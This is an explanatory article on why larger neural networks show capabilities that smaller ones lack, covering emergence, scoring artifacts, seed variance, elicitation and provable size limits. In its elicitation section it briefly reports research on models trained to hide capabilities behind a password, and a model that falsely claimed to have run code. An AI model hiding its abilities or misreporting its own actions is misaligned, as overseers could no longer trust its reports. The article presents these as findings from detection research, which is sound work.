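# Why a Capability Can Be Missing from a Small Neural Network and Present in a Larger One

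## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions, using numbers adjusted during training. Engineers can build the same design at many sizes, and a large version can often do something that a small version cannot, even after the same training on the same data. Researchers have proposed several explanations, some about what a small network can hold and others about what training does to it. These explanations predict different measurements on any given pair of networks.

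Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the AI company OpenAI, described one such pair in 2020 in episode 94 of the Lex Fridman Podcast. He and his colleagues had trained networks to predict the next character in Amazon product reviews. The networks were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read a text one character at a time and carry a set of numbers, one per cell, from each character to the next. A network with 500 cells did not capture sentiment (whether the reviewer was happy or unhappy with the product). In a network with 4,000 cells, one cell tracked sentiment. Neither network was given labels marking reviews as positive or negative.

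Sutskever's explanation is that a network learning to predict text first picks up coarse patterns, such as the spaces between words or the capital letter that tends to come soon after certain punctuation. It learns spelling later, then syntax, and only then the meaning of the text. In Sutskever's words, "at some point you run out of syntax to model". According to this theory, a larger network reaches that point quickly and can then improve only by modeling meaning, while a small network never reaches it.

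The size comparison comes only from the interview. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) report sentiment results for only one size, 4,096 units ("unit", "cell" and "neuron" all mean the same thing here). They trained smaller candidates while choosing a design, but report only how well those modelled text. *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), OpenAI's announcement of the work, attributes the effect to "certain large neural networks" but doesn't compare sizes either. These sources give no accuracy figure for the 500-cell network, no training time, and no indication of whether anyone trained it twice. It is also unclear from Sutskever's remark whether the small network had no information about sentiment or only lacked a single cell devoted to it, which would be a very different finding.

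Denk (2018) partly checked this result in *Finding Semantic Units in Deep Language Models*, a bachelor's thesis at the University of Freiburg, by repeating the experiment with 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 units. Sentiment classification improved with each increase in size and with more training text. With only 0.2 million reviews, no sentiment unit appeared. For telling spam from ordinary email, however, the best single unit in the 1,024-unit network did better than the best one in the 4,096-unit network. Denk's smallest network is still twice the size of Sutskever's small one, so the thesis supports the trend but doesn't confirm that sentiment was absent at 500 units.

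### A layer of two neurons

A neuron computes one number, called its activity, by multiplying each of its inputs by a weight and adding up the products. Most networks then apply a fixed function to the sum, such as one that turns negative sums into zero, but the example below leaves this step out. A layer is a group of neurons that work in parallel, and its width is the number of neurons in it.

Take a layer of width 2 whose inputs are the number of times three words occur in a review. Its weights are these:

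| Word counted | Weight in neuron A | Weight in neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| "great" | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| "broken" | −0.6 | −0.8 |
| "book" | 0.8 | −0.6 |

A review contains "great" three times and "book" once. Neuron A has activity 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6, and neuron B has 3 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.6 = 1.8.

A network's parameters are its adjustable numbers. This layer has six. The 4,096-unit review network has 86,245,112, according to Wolfram's *Sentiment Language Model Trained on Amazon Product Review Data*. The number of parameters grows faster than the width because every cell in an LSTM takes input from every other cell. Denk found that doubling the number of units made the saved file four times as large. By that rule, a network with 4,000 cells is 8 times as wide as one with 500 and has about 64 times as many parameters.

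A network's width can also increase while its parameter count stays about the same. In OpenAI's *Block Sparse GPU Kernels*, researchers fixed most of the weights at zero, which let them train LSTMs of almost twenty thousand units, five times wider than an ordinary network with a similar number of parameters. At roughly equal parameter counts, the networks with most weights at zero did better on every sentiment dataset they tried. "Larger" can therefore mean either wider or having more parameters, and anyone explaining why a larger network has a capability must choose one meaning.

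### Features as directions

The activities of neurons A and B, 2.6 and 1.8, can serve as coordinates, so the review becomes the point (2.6, 1.8) on a sheet of paper. A layer of three neurons would need a third axis, and a layer of 4,096 neurons gives a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) calls this the activation space. Nobody can picture 4,096 dimensions, but the arithmetic is the same as in two.

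A feature is a property of the input that the network can represent and use. The two features in the example are sentiment, defined here as the number of "great"s minus the number of "broken"s, and how much the review talks about books. Each "great" moves the point by 0.6 along A's axis and 0.8 along B's, and each "broken" moves it back by the same amount, so sentiment has the direction (0.6, 0.8) in the space. The book topic has the direction (0.8, −0.6).

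We read a feature by taking the dot product of the activity with the feature's direction, which means multiplying the numbers pairwise and adding the products. For sentiment this gives 2.6 × 0.6 + 1.8 × 0.8 = 3.0, which is correct because the review has three "great"s and no "broken". For the topic it gives 2.6 × 0.8 − 1.8 × 0.6 = 1.0, also correct. Neuron A alone would be misleading, since a review that mentions "book" three times and expresses no opinion puts it at 2.4.

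Real networks may not be this tidy, but *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) adopts the working assumption that they are close. It treats a layer's activity as a sum of directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present in the input. The evidence for this includes many experiments in which a simple weighted sum of activities recovers a concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that the assumption is "a useful approximation that holds in some settings".

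It held well enough for sentiment. Radford and colleagues ran labelled sentences from film reviews through their trained network, recorded the final activities of its 4,096 units for each sentence, and fitted one weight per unit to separate positive from negative. The weighted sum correctly classified 91.8% of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a standard test, where the previous best was 90.2%. They concluded that one neuron held nearly all of this information, but *Interpretability and Feature Representations* disputes that interpretation.

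Two features can interfere with each other, and how much depends on the angle between their directions. The overlap of two directions $u$ and $v$ is the cosine of that angle:

$$\text{overlap}(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Here $\|u\|$ is the length of $u$. The overlap is 1 when the directions coincide, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Sentiment and topic have overlap 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0, which is why neither affected the reading of the other.

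Now add a third feature, whether the product was a gift, with direction (1, 0). Its overlap with the sentiment direction is 0.6. If the same review also mentions a gift once, the point shifts to (3.6, 1.8), and the sentiment reading becomes 3.6 × 0.6 + 1.8 × 0.8 = 3.6, although the true value is still 3. Another direction for the gift feature could reduce this error, but it would disturb the topic reading more, because no third direction in a plane is at right angles to both of the others. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied small networks that nevertheless represent more features than they have dimensions. This can work when few features are present at once, because most of the possible errors then seldom occur.

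### How training sets the weights

The table gives its weights without explaining where they came from. A real network starts with random weights, generated using a number called the seed, and training changes them step by step. To show one step, we can keep the table as it is and add an output that should equal the review's sentiment. The output is a weighted sum of A and B, and its two weights start at random values, say 0.1 and −0.2.

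For the first review, the output is 2.6 × 0.1 − 1.8 × 0.2 = −0.1, but it should be 3. The loss measures how wrong the output is. Using the squared error, the loss is 3.1² = 9.61. The gradient is how fast the loss would change if each weight rose slightly. Here it is −16.12 for the weight on A and −11.16 for the weight on B, so raising either weight slightly lowers the loss. Gradient descent moves every weight a small distance against its gradient. With a step size of 0.01, the weights become 0.261 and −0.088, the output rises to 0.52, and the loss falls to 6.15.

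The step also changed the overlap between the output weights and the sentiment direction from −0.45 to 0.31. One review is not enough to determine the weights, since 0 and 1.667 would also give exactly 3 for it. Over many reviews with different topics, only 0.6 and 0.8 fit them all, and repeated steps bring the weights to those values.

Radford and colleagues trained the review network the same way, but on a much larger scale. They made one million updates, each computed from 128 stretches of text, with 256 bytes in each stretch (a byte is roughly one character of English). They used Adam, a version of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. Training took about a month. The final loss was 1.12 bits per byte, which means the network gave the correct next byte a probability of about 0.46 on average (using the geometric mean).

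A real network differs from the example in two ways that matter for what follows. First, the example's layer already contained the sentiment direction, so training only had to fit the output weights to it. A real network's weights all start out random, so training has to build both the direction and the weights that use it. Second, the review network's loss has no term for sentiment. It measures only errors in predicting the next character, so training favors a sentiment direction only to the extent that sentiment helps with that prediction. After "it arrived and I", for example, a pleased reviewer is more likely to continue with "love" and a displeased one with "returned". Radford and colleagues suggested that sentiment may help a good deal in this way, but left open why their network represented it so cleanly.

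### Six possible causes

Sutskever's theory explains the order in which a network learns things, but not why sentiment is missing from the small network. This could happen because the network ran out of neurons, because training never reached sentiment, or because the network learned it and then overwrote it.

A small network can lack a capability for more than one reason at once. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) treat three explanations as complementary: limits on what a network can represent, how efficiently it uses data, and competition between tasks during training. They also distinguish an undertrained small network, which would catch up with more data, from one whose loss would stay above the larger network's even with unlimited data.

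For the missing sentiment of the 500-cell network, the candidates are these:

- The measurement hides the capability. A different test or a finer score, applied to the same network without any further training, would show that it can tell positive reviews from negative ones.
- The small network cannot compute it. No choice of weights at that size would do the task, whether someone set them by hand or trained the network on sentiment and nothing else.
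- The feature is there, but spread over many neurons. A weighted sum of all 500 activities would give the sentiment of new reviews accurately, while every single neuron did badly.
- There is no room for the feature. Even the best weighted sum would make large errors, mostly when other features were active, and the errors would shrink if the same network had fewer other features to represent.
- Training does not find it. The network would keep a sentiment direction, and reach a lower loss, if someone built one into its starting weights, yet from random starting weights it would usually fail to develop one.
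- Training finds it and loses it again. Copies of the network saved at short intervals would show sentiment becoming readable just after a batch of reviews that depend on it, then fading before the next such batch.

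## Checking that the small network really lacks the capability

The first cause to rule out is faulty measurement, because the other five matter only if the small network really lacks the capability. Most of the evidence comes from language models, which predict the next piece of a text, as the review network does. Since 2022, researchers have debated whether these models really gain abilities suddenly as they grow.

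### How the score can create a jump

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. As model size increases, the score stays near chance up to some point and then climbs well above it. On a test of short arithmetic problems, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero below 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models did so below 68 billion. OpenAI trained every size of GPT-3 on the same amount of text, so extra training text can't explain its jump.

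When even the largest available network fails at a task, people can mistake the reason for the failure. GPT-3, even with 175 billion parameters, did no better than guessing at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the network's design was the cause. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later did better than guessing on the same test without the design change they had proposed.

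Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, objected that the jumps often come from the scoring. A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or digits. Suppose an answer has five tokens and counts as correct only if all five are right. If each token is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability $p^5$:

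| Chance that each token is right | Answers that are exactly right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2% | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |

The network improves by the same amount from each row to the next. The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, while the share of exact answers hardly moves at first and then shoots up. Schaeffer and colleagues put size into the argument by assuming that the loss per token is $(N/c)^{\alpha}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters, $c$ is a positive constant and $\alpha$ is a negative one. The loss then falls smoothly as $N$ grows, and for an answer of $L$ tokens

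$$\text{share of exact answers} \approx \left[\exp\left(-(N/c)^{\alpha}\right)\right]^{L}.$$

The apparent jump gets sharper as answers get longer. Errors in real answers are not independent, but the curves calculated by assuming independence resemble the published ones.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested four sizes of GPT-3 on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. The ability to give exact answers seemed to emerge suddenly in larger models, but scoring the same outputs by the number of tokens that would have to change to make them correct showed gradual improvement. The paper also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tests, and found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scores. One was exact match, and the other gives a multiple-choice answer full marks if the right option has the highest probability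 and zero otherwise.

A short test scored by exact match can miss a capability that a small network partly has. A network that gets each token right 30% of the time will score zero on 100 five-token questions about 78% of the time. It would need about 1,230 questions to have a 95% chance of getting even one exactly right. When Schaeffer and colleagues added more questions, every size of GPT-3 scored above chance on both kinds of arithmetic they tested, even by exact match.

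Wei and colleagues had already considered this objection and thought it incomplete, because it doesn't explain why the intermediate steps of a calculation suddenly become better than chance. They also pointed out that many emergent tasks only require picking a category, so there is no long answer to get exactly right. Schaeffer and colleagues reply to the second point by arguing that picking the most probable option also involves a threshold. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when they used the Brier score, the squared error between the probabilities a model gives and the right answer.

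The Brier score can improve without any gain in knowledge, which weakens that reply. Suppose two networks know nothing about a four-option test. One puts all its probability on a random option, and the other gives each option 0.25. The first has an average Brier score of 1.5 and the second 0.75, where lower is better. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, warn that a falling Brier score need not mean progress on the task. When they instead measured the probability of the right option on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, the jump remained. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, got the same result on MMLU and on a test of common sense.

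The two sides now disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Schaeffer and colleagues never claimed that all emergence is an artifact. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, points to further cases that persist under continuous scores. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, from November 2026, concludes that the choice of score explains only some reported jumps, since researchers also see sharp changes in continuous scores and in internal activity during single training runs. Researchers still don't know which jumps in behavior come from a change in how the network works.

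For the review network, a pass-or-fail verdict is a bigger risk than long answers, because "did not capture sentiment" could describe an accuracy of 50% or 60%. If a network guesses on 400 reviews, half of them positive, the standard error of its accuracy is 2.5 percentage points, so 53% would be hard to tell from chance. The standard error falls to half a point with 10,000 reviews.

### One training run is not enough

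Most graphs of ability against size show a single training run at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained 200 networks at each size that differed only in their random seed. The networks were small transformers, the design behind current language models, and the main task was addition. They trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers, so a network passed only if it had learned a method that carries over to longer numbers.

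At many sizes the scores formed two clusters, one high and one low. As the networks grew, the share of runs scoring above 20% rose gradually, but the most common score jumped from failure to success at one size. Anyone who trained only one network per size would probably have seen that jump and taken it for a threshold. The average score rose smoothly, but often hardly any runs scored near it.

There was also a real threshold at a much smaller size. Highly successful runs first appeared at three layers or, in networks with six layers, at a width of 128. Zhao and colleagues also trained 250 networks per size on a second task, counting. No one-layer network passed at any width, while about three quarters of the two-layer networks at one fixed width did. Over part of the range of widths, a smaller share of the wider networks passed, and the average score fell even though the successful runs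 kept improving.

Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis for addition with a continuous score, the loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer. The runs still fell into separate clusters, so all-or-nothing scoring did not produce them.

Training large language models hundreds of times would cost too much, so the researchers started with two existing sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. They replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random weights, then trained the models further on news articles mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mix, runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into two clusters, one near 0% accuracy and one at or above the 25% expected from guessing. All runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model ended up around 25% or higher. This comparison is less clean than the one for addition,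 because the larger model went through its training data five times and the smaller one only twice.

How many seeds are enough? Suppose the small network would succeed in one run out of five. The chance that $n$ runs all fail is $0.8^n$, which is 80% for one run, 51% for three and 11% for ten. It first drops below 5% at 14 runs. For a success rate $q$, the number of runs needed is $\ln 0.05 / \ln(1-q)$, rounded up:

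| True success rate of the small network | Runs needed for a 95% chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |

If a small network fails in all fourteen training runs, its success rate is probably below about 20%, but it may not be zero. One success on a large enough test proves that a network of that size can have the capability. Comparing a single small network with a single large one gives very weak evidence of a difference between the sizes. Even if both sizes succeed in half of their runs, the small network will fail and the large one will succeed in a quarter of random pairs.

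Besides the seed, training settings such as the step size can also make a run go wrong, and using the same settings for both networks can handicap the small one. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) tried random settings on language models of different sizes. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the settings gave a loss close to the best possible, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Trying four random settings therefore gives about a 28% chance of finding a good one for the small model and a 73% chance for the large one. Reaching a 95% chance takes 37 tries for the small model and 10 for the large one.

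### Asking in an easier way

Sometimes a network has a capability that a test doesn't reveal. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, borrowed this idea from research on children, who may fail a test because they don't understand the instructions. They compared harder and easier tests of the same capability. For grammar, the harder test was to show a model two sentences and ask which was more correct, and the easier one was to check which sentence the model gave a higher probability. For reasoning problems, the harder test was to have the model write out an answer, and the easier one was to have it choose between given answers.

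Scores were lower with the harder formats, and the gap was largest for models with fewer parameters or less training. A harder format can therefore make a small network fail where a large one succeeds, even if both have the underlying ability. The runs of Qwen2.5 near 0% are an extreme case. They did worse than guessing because they never learned to reply with one of the options, so their scores don't measure their knowledge of the subjects. Hu and Frank note that easier formats have problems too, since the network may favor one of the given answers merely because its words are more common.

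The 500-cell review network can't follow instructions, so the easiest test is to have it predict text, as it was trained to do. After each review, we can compare the probabilities it gives to "I love it" and "I returned it" as the next words. One phrase may be more common whatever the review, so we check whether their relative probabilities change between happy and unhappy reviews.

A stronger test is to fine-tune the network briefly, training it a little further on examples of the task. Snell and colleagues did this with saved copies of language models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on MMLU or school mathematics problems, some models that had been too weak to beat the baseline could do so, and with more examples even weaker models could. By tracking how the weakest model able to beat the baseline changed, they could in some cases predict whether models trained with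 up to four times as much computation would have the ability without fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning can bring out an ability the network already had, but it can also teach a new one, so success alone doesn't show that the ability was there before. The amount of training needed helps tell the two apart. *Bits That Count* measures how much useful information a model takes in during fine-tuning, and finds that bringing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to the same level. In many cases, a single example brought out a large part of the ability. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* instead limits how many parameters are trained, and finds that adjusting only 10 to 100 randomly chosen ones closed up to half of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one.

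Researchers can test a method for drawing out capabilities on models with deliberately hidden ones, because they know the right answer in advance. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, trained language models to show certain capabilities only after a password, and then tried to bring them out without it. Fine-tuning worked best, and giving a few solved examples in the prompt also worked reasonably well.

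Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, show why the test needs a control. One of their models sometimes falsely claimed to have run computer code, though ordinary test prompts didn't reveal this. They fine-tuned the model on examples of that behavior and, separately, on two behaviors that no search had found in it. When they trained only 5% of the trainable weights, the first behavior reached 64% of its level under full fine-tuning, and the other two reached 0%. The difference disappeared when they trained all the weights, and the model learned nothing when they trained too few. These behaviors were habits that the model was already able to produce, so the exact percentages may not carry over to capabilities.

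For sentiment, we could give the same 20 labelled reviews to the trained 500-cell network and to one with random weights. If only the trained network improves on new reviews, its earlier training helped. But that training might have taught it about words in general rather than sentiment. As a second control, we could teach the trained network some other property of reviews that it had no reason to learn before. If it had already learned something about sentiment, it should pick up sentiment much faster than the other property.

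### Partial progress and the loss

A larger network may be better at a task than a smaller one even when both fail it. Wei and colleagues found that, on six emergent tasks from BIG-Bench, the loss on the right answer fell as models grew, even at sizes where the usual scores stayed near chance. Graded measures like this are most useful for small networks. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, a 2026 study of models with 153 million to 1.5 billion parameters, notes that accuracy on a single task varies considerably between saved copies, particularly for small models, and that bits per byte generally gives smoother trends.

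Part of such an improvement may have nothing to do with the task. A network that learns to answer multiple-choice questions with one of the four letters lowers its loss a good deal without getting any better at picking the right one. A safer measure is the right option's share of the probability given to all four, which stays at 25% on average until the network can distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Progress can also be confined to part of the test. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether a claimed jump holds across subsets of the questions as well as across scores and prompts. A small review network might, for example, classify "great" and "terrible" correctly but fail on "not as great as I hoped".

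The network's overall loss is another measure of its progress in training. Du and colleagues trained more than 30 language models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same collection of text. On 12 tasks, models with the same loss scored about the same regardless of size. Scores on four of the tasks, including MMLU and school mathematics, stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. Snell and colleagues found that models of different sizes but equal loss also score about the same after fine-tuning.

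This suggests comparing any small network with a copy of the larger one from early in its training, when its loss equaled the small network's final loss. If the early copy also lacks the capability, the small network probably lacks it because its loss never got low enough. It may have needed more training, or it may have been too small to go lower. If the early copy has the capability, size affects it in some way that the loss doesn't measure. Sutskever's theory predicts the first result for sentiment, since both networks would still be learning spelling and syntax.

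In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, however, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. Measuring the loss on different text could also reverse which of two training datasets seemed better. *Small-Scale Experiments* reviews the later evidence and still accepts that models with equal loss have equal capabilities, provided they were trained on the same data. Du and colleagues' figure of 2.2 therefore can't be relied on for models trained on other text.

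Even with equal data, loss may not be a reliable guide to capability. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares versions of a 1-billion-parameter model that differ only in weight decay, a setting that keeps weights small. The version with the lowest loss, 2.609, did noticeably worse after fine-tuning than versions with losses of 2.621 and 2.706. Zhao and colleagues found that training loss varied smoothly across 80 seeds while the loss on MMLU questions formed clusters, so runs with nearly the same overall loss can differ in what they can do. Du and colleagues trained one model for each combination of size and data, so their results would not reveal such differences. Loss is a better predictor than size when the data is fixed, but it can't replace testing the capability itself over several seeds.

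### When to look inside the network

It makes sense to look for an internal cause if the small network stays at chance on a graded score in at least 14 well-tuned runs, most runs of the large network succeed, and neither an easier format nor brief fine-tuning closes the gap. The only evidence for the 500-cell network is one remark in an interview, which falls far short of this standard.

If a few of the small networks succeed, a network of that size can compute the answer and hold the feature, so the cause of the other failures must lie in training. The best comparison is then between successful and failed networks of the same size, because size can't explain any difference between them. If 20 examples are enough to bring out the capability, the network probably already had the information, and what remains is to find where it stores that information and why its output didn't use it.

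If the small network learns the task only after further training on thousands of examples, it is large enough for the task, but its original training either never produced the solution or didn't keep it. If it still fails after several runs with different random seeds and good training settings, it may be too small for the task.

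## Checking whether a network that small could do the task at all

A small network may fail in every run because no setting of its weights can do the task. This is the strictest sense in which a task can require a minimum network size. Mathematicians can prove such minimums for simple tasks, and a few of the proofs extend to the designs used in language models.

### Tasks with a provable minimum

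In a review, "good" is praise and "bad" is a complaint, but "not" reverses both. Let $x_1$ be 1 if the review contains "not" and 0 otherwise, and let $x_2$ be 1 if its opinion word is "bad" and 0 if it is "good". The review is negative when exactly one of the two numbers is 1. This function is called XOR, short for "exclusive or".

| Review | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Negative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "good" | 0 | 0 | no |
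| "not good" | 1 | 0 | yes |
| "bad" | 0 | 1 | yes |
| "not bad" | 1 | 1 | no |

Suppose a single neuron could do this by outputting "negative" when $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b > 0$ and "positive" otherwise. The two negative reviews require $w_1 + b > 0$ and $w_2 + b > 0$, which add up to $w_1 + w_2 + 2b > 0$. The two positive ones require $b \le 0$ and $w_1 + w_2 + b \le 0$, which add up to $w_1 + w_2 + 2b \le 0$. These two sums contradict each other, so a single neuron can classify at most three of the four reviews correctly.

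Adding a hidden layer, which sits between the inputs and the output, solves the problem. Two hidden neurons are enough if they replace negative sums with zero. One computes $\max(0, x_1 + x_2)$ and the other computes $\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$. The output is the first minus twice the second, which gives 0, 1, 1 and 0 for the four rows of the table. If the neurons did not replace negative sums with zero, the hidden layer would not help, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum.

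When a small network fails in training, it can be hard to tell whether it is too small for the task or was just unlucky. Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, describes networks with one hidden layer that had to tell points in a disk from points in a ring around it. Each width had five runs with different seeds. With one hidden neuron, accuracy stayed between 71% and 73%, about the best a single straight line can do. No run with two hidden neurons reached 100%, one of the five runs with three did, and all five with four did. Each hidden neuron contributes one straight cut, and closing off a region of the plane takes at least three, so two neurons can't solve the task. Zero successes out of five is so close to one out of five that we need this geometric argument to tell that two neurons are too few, while three are only unreliable.

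The blog post *Why do LLMs have emergent properties?* gives an example from digital circuits. The task is to add one to a byte, an eight-bit number from 0 to 255, with 255 wrapping round to 0. The circuit consists of logic gates, each of which turns one or two bits into one. In principle we could test every possible circuit in order of size, so there must be a smallest number of gates, K, that works.

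The post doesn't give a value for K, but it must be between 8 and 14. The usual method flips the lowest bit, then flips each higher bit if all the bits below it are 1, which takes 14 gates (one NOT, seven XOR and six AND). Any circuit needs at least 8 gates because the eight output bits are all different functions, and none of them simply repeats an input bit. Raising the lower limit would require a proof that no 8-gate circuit works.

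The post argues that a circuit gets no partial credit when every byte must be right, but an ordinary test would give it plenty. A circuit that handles the lowest seven bits and copies the top one needs only 12 gates and scores 99.2%, because it is wrong for just two inputs, 127 and 255. Four gates are enough for 87.5%. The minimum size for perfect answers can therefore be a poor guide to the size at which a network starts to do well.

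### When one layer is too few

The best-known minimum for transformers is the number of layers needed to find the most recent earlier copy of the current token and output the token that followed it. For example, suppose a review begins "The Velmora arrived broken" and ends "I want a refund for my Vel", and the brand was not in the network's training data. To continue with "mora", the network has to find the earlier "Vel" and copy the token that came next.

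A transformer layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. At each position, a head forms a query from the token there and compares it with a key formed from each other token. It then adds up the contents of those positions, with larger weights for better matches. The keys and queries can also depend on position. Two layers solve the copying task like this:

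1. In the first layer, a head at each position copies the token from the position just before it. The position holding "mora" now also carries the label "preceded by 'Vel'".
2. In the second layer, the final "Vel" forms a query that matches this label. The head then copies "mora" to the output.

Researchers call the second-layer head an induction head. *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that two layers with one head each are enough, even without the other parts of a normal transformer layer. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) extends the two-layer result to patterns that require the network to match several preceding tokens.

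With only one layer, nothing at the position of "mora" records that "Vel" came before it. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, derived a lower bound from this difficulty by imagining two people, Alice and Bob. Alice has a list of $k$ bits, $f_1$ to $f_k$. Bob has a number $i$ and wants to know $f_i$, but Alice doesn't know $i$ and can send only one message. The message needs at least $k$ bits, because if it were shorter, two different lists would produce the same message, and Bob would get the wrong answer for some bit on which they differ.

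Now put Alice's bits into a text of $n = 2k+1$ tokens:

$$e_1, f_1, e_2, f_2, \dots, e_k, f_k, ?$$

Bob sets $e_i$ to "?" and all the other $e$'s to 0. The token that followed the earlier "?" is $f_i$, so any network that solves the copying task gives Bob the answer. At the last position, the output of one attention head has the form

$$\frac{S_A + S_B + S_?}{Z_A + Z_B + Z_?}$$

where each $Z$ is a sum of attention weights and each $S$ is the matching weighted sum of contents. The subscript A marks Alice's tokens, B marks Bob's, and the question mark is the final token, which both know. In a one-layer network, each of Alice's terms depends only on its own token, its position and the final "?". Alice can therefore compute $S_A$ and $Z_A$ without knowing $i$ and send them in compressed form, and Bob can finish the calculation.

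If the network has $h$ heads, width $m$ and $p$ bits of precision per number, this message is $Chmp$ bits long for some constant $C$. Since it must have at least $k$ bits,

$$hmp \ge \frac{n-1}{2C}.$$

The size of a one-layer network must therefore grow in proportion to the length of the text. With two layers, the number of heads and the width can stay fixed, and the precision only has to grow with the logarithm of the length. The argument fails for two layers because the first layer mixes information from Bob's tokens into Alice's.

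This bound rules out little in practice. For a single layer with 12 heads, a width of 768 and 16-bit numbers, $hmp$ is 147,456. Even if $C$ were as small as 1, the bound would exclude this network only for texts longer than about 295,000 tokens. The bound also applies only to networks that must be right on every possible text, and on ordinary reviews a network can often guess the next word in some other way.

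Experiments with much smaller networks favor two layers. According to Sanford and colleagues, an earlier group struggled to train one-layer transformers on the task but succeeded with two-layer ones. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), the loss of two-layer networks dropped suddenly when the induction circuit formed. Once it had formed, cutting the direct link between the first-layer heads and the output left accuracy at 99.98%. Earlier in training, those heads had directly helped lower the loss, which suggests that one layer can provide a partial solution.

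*The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) notes that a limit similar to the one for copying applies to checking whether brackets are properly nested. Such a limit may also apply to the counting task that all of Zhao and colleagues' one-layer networks failed, but failed runs don't prove this.

### Computing features takes more neurons than storing them

A layer can store more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) asked how many new features a layer can compute from stored ones. For example, it could compute "contains both 'not' and 'good'" from a feature for each word. When few features are active at once, about $\log m'$ neurons can be enough to store $m'$ features. To compute $m'$ features of this kind, a network needs at least about $\sqrt{m' \log m'}$ neurons and $m' \log m'$ parameters,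 ignoring constant factors.

The proof works by counting the weight settings a network would need to be able to rearrange $m$ features into any order. There are $m!$ possible orders (the product of all whole numbers from 1 to $m$), and each needs its own setting, so the weights must hold at least $\log_2(m!)$ bits. For a million features, that is about 18.5 million bits, which takes about 1,520 neurons in a single square layer with 8-bit weights. The number of neurons needed only to store the features grows with the logarithm of $m$, which is about 20 here. Adler and Shavit also designed networks that come close to their lower bound, so the bound can't be raised much.

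This bound is hard to use for any one network, though, because it applies to a design that must handle every task in a family. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that one fixed task may need less width. For example, a network that always computes "both are present" for every pair of features can be narrower than the bound for arbitrary lists of pairs. The constants also matter. The width of one published design grows with the eighth power of the logarithm of the number of features. For a million features, Shi and colleagues put that power at about 25 billion, before any constant factor.

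There is also evidence that a network can leave out features it is large enough to compute. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim in which 50 neurons had to apply a simple function to each of 100 sparse features. When training minimized the squared error, the network handled half the features and dropped the rest. When training minimized a higher power of the error, which penalizes large errors more heavily, the same number of neurons handled all 100 about equally well, though imperfectly. Each feature used five to seven neurons, and each neuron was used for 10 to 12 features. Someone who saw only the squared-error network might have concluded that 50 neurons were too few to handle all 100 features.

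### How many facts fit

A few weights can encode a rule such as XOR that covers many examples, but arbitrary facts have to be stored individually, because knowing one person's birthday doesn't help with anyone else's. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many facts language models can store by training them on invented biographies, which gave each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. The place of work follows from the employer, so it adds no information. The other details were chosen at random from lists of known length, such as 300 universities and 100 subjects. Together with a random pronoun, they contain about 48 bits of information per person.

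After training on each fact 1,000 times, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter. A million facts of 50 bits each, roughly a million such biographies, come to 50 million bits, so a network would need about 25 million parameters to store them.

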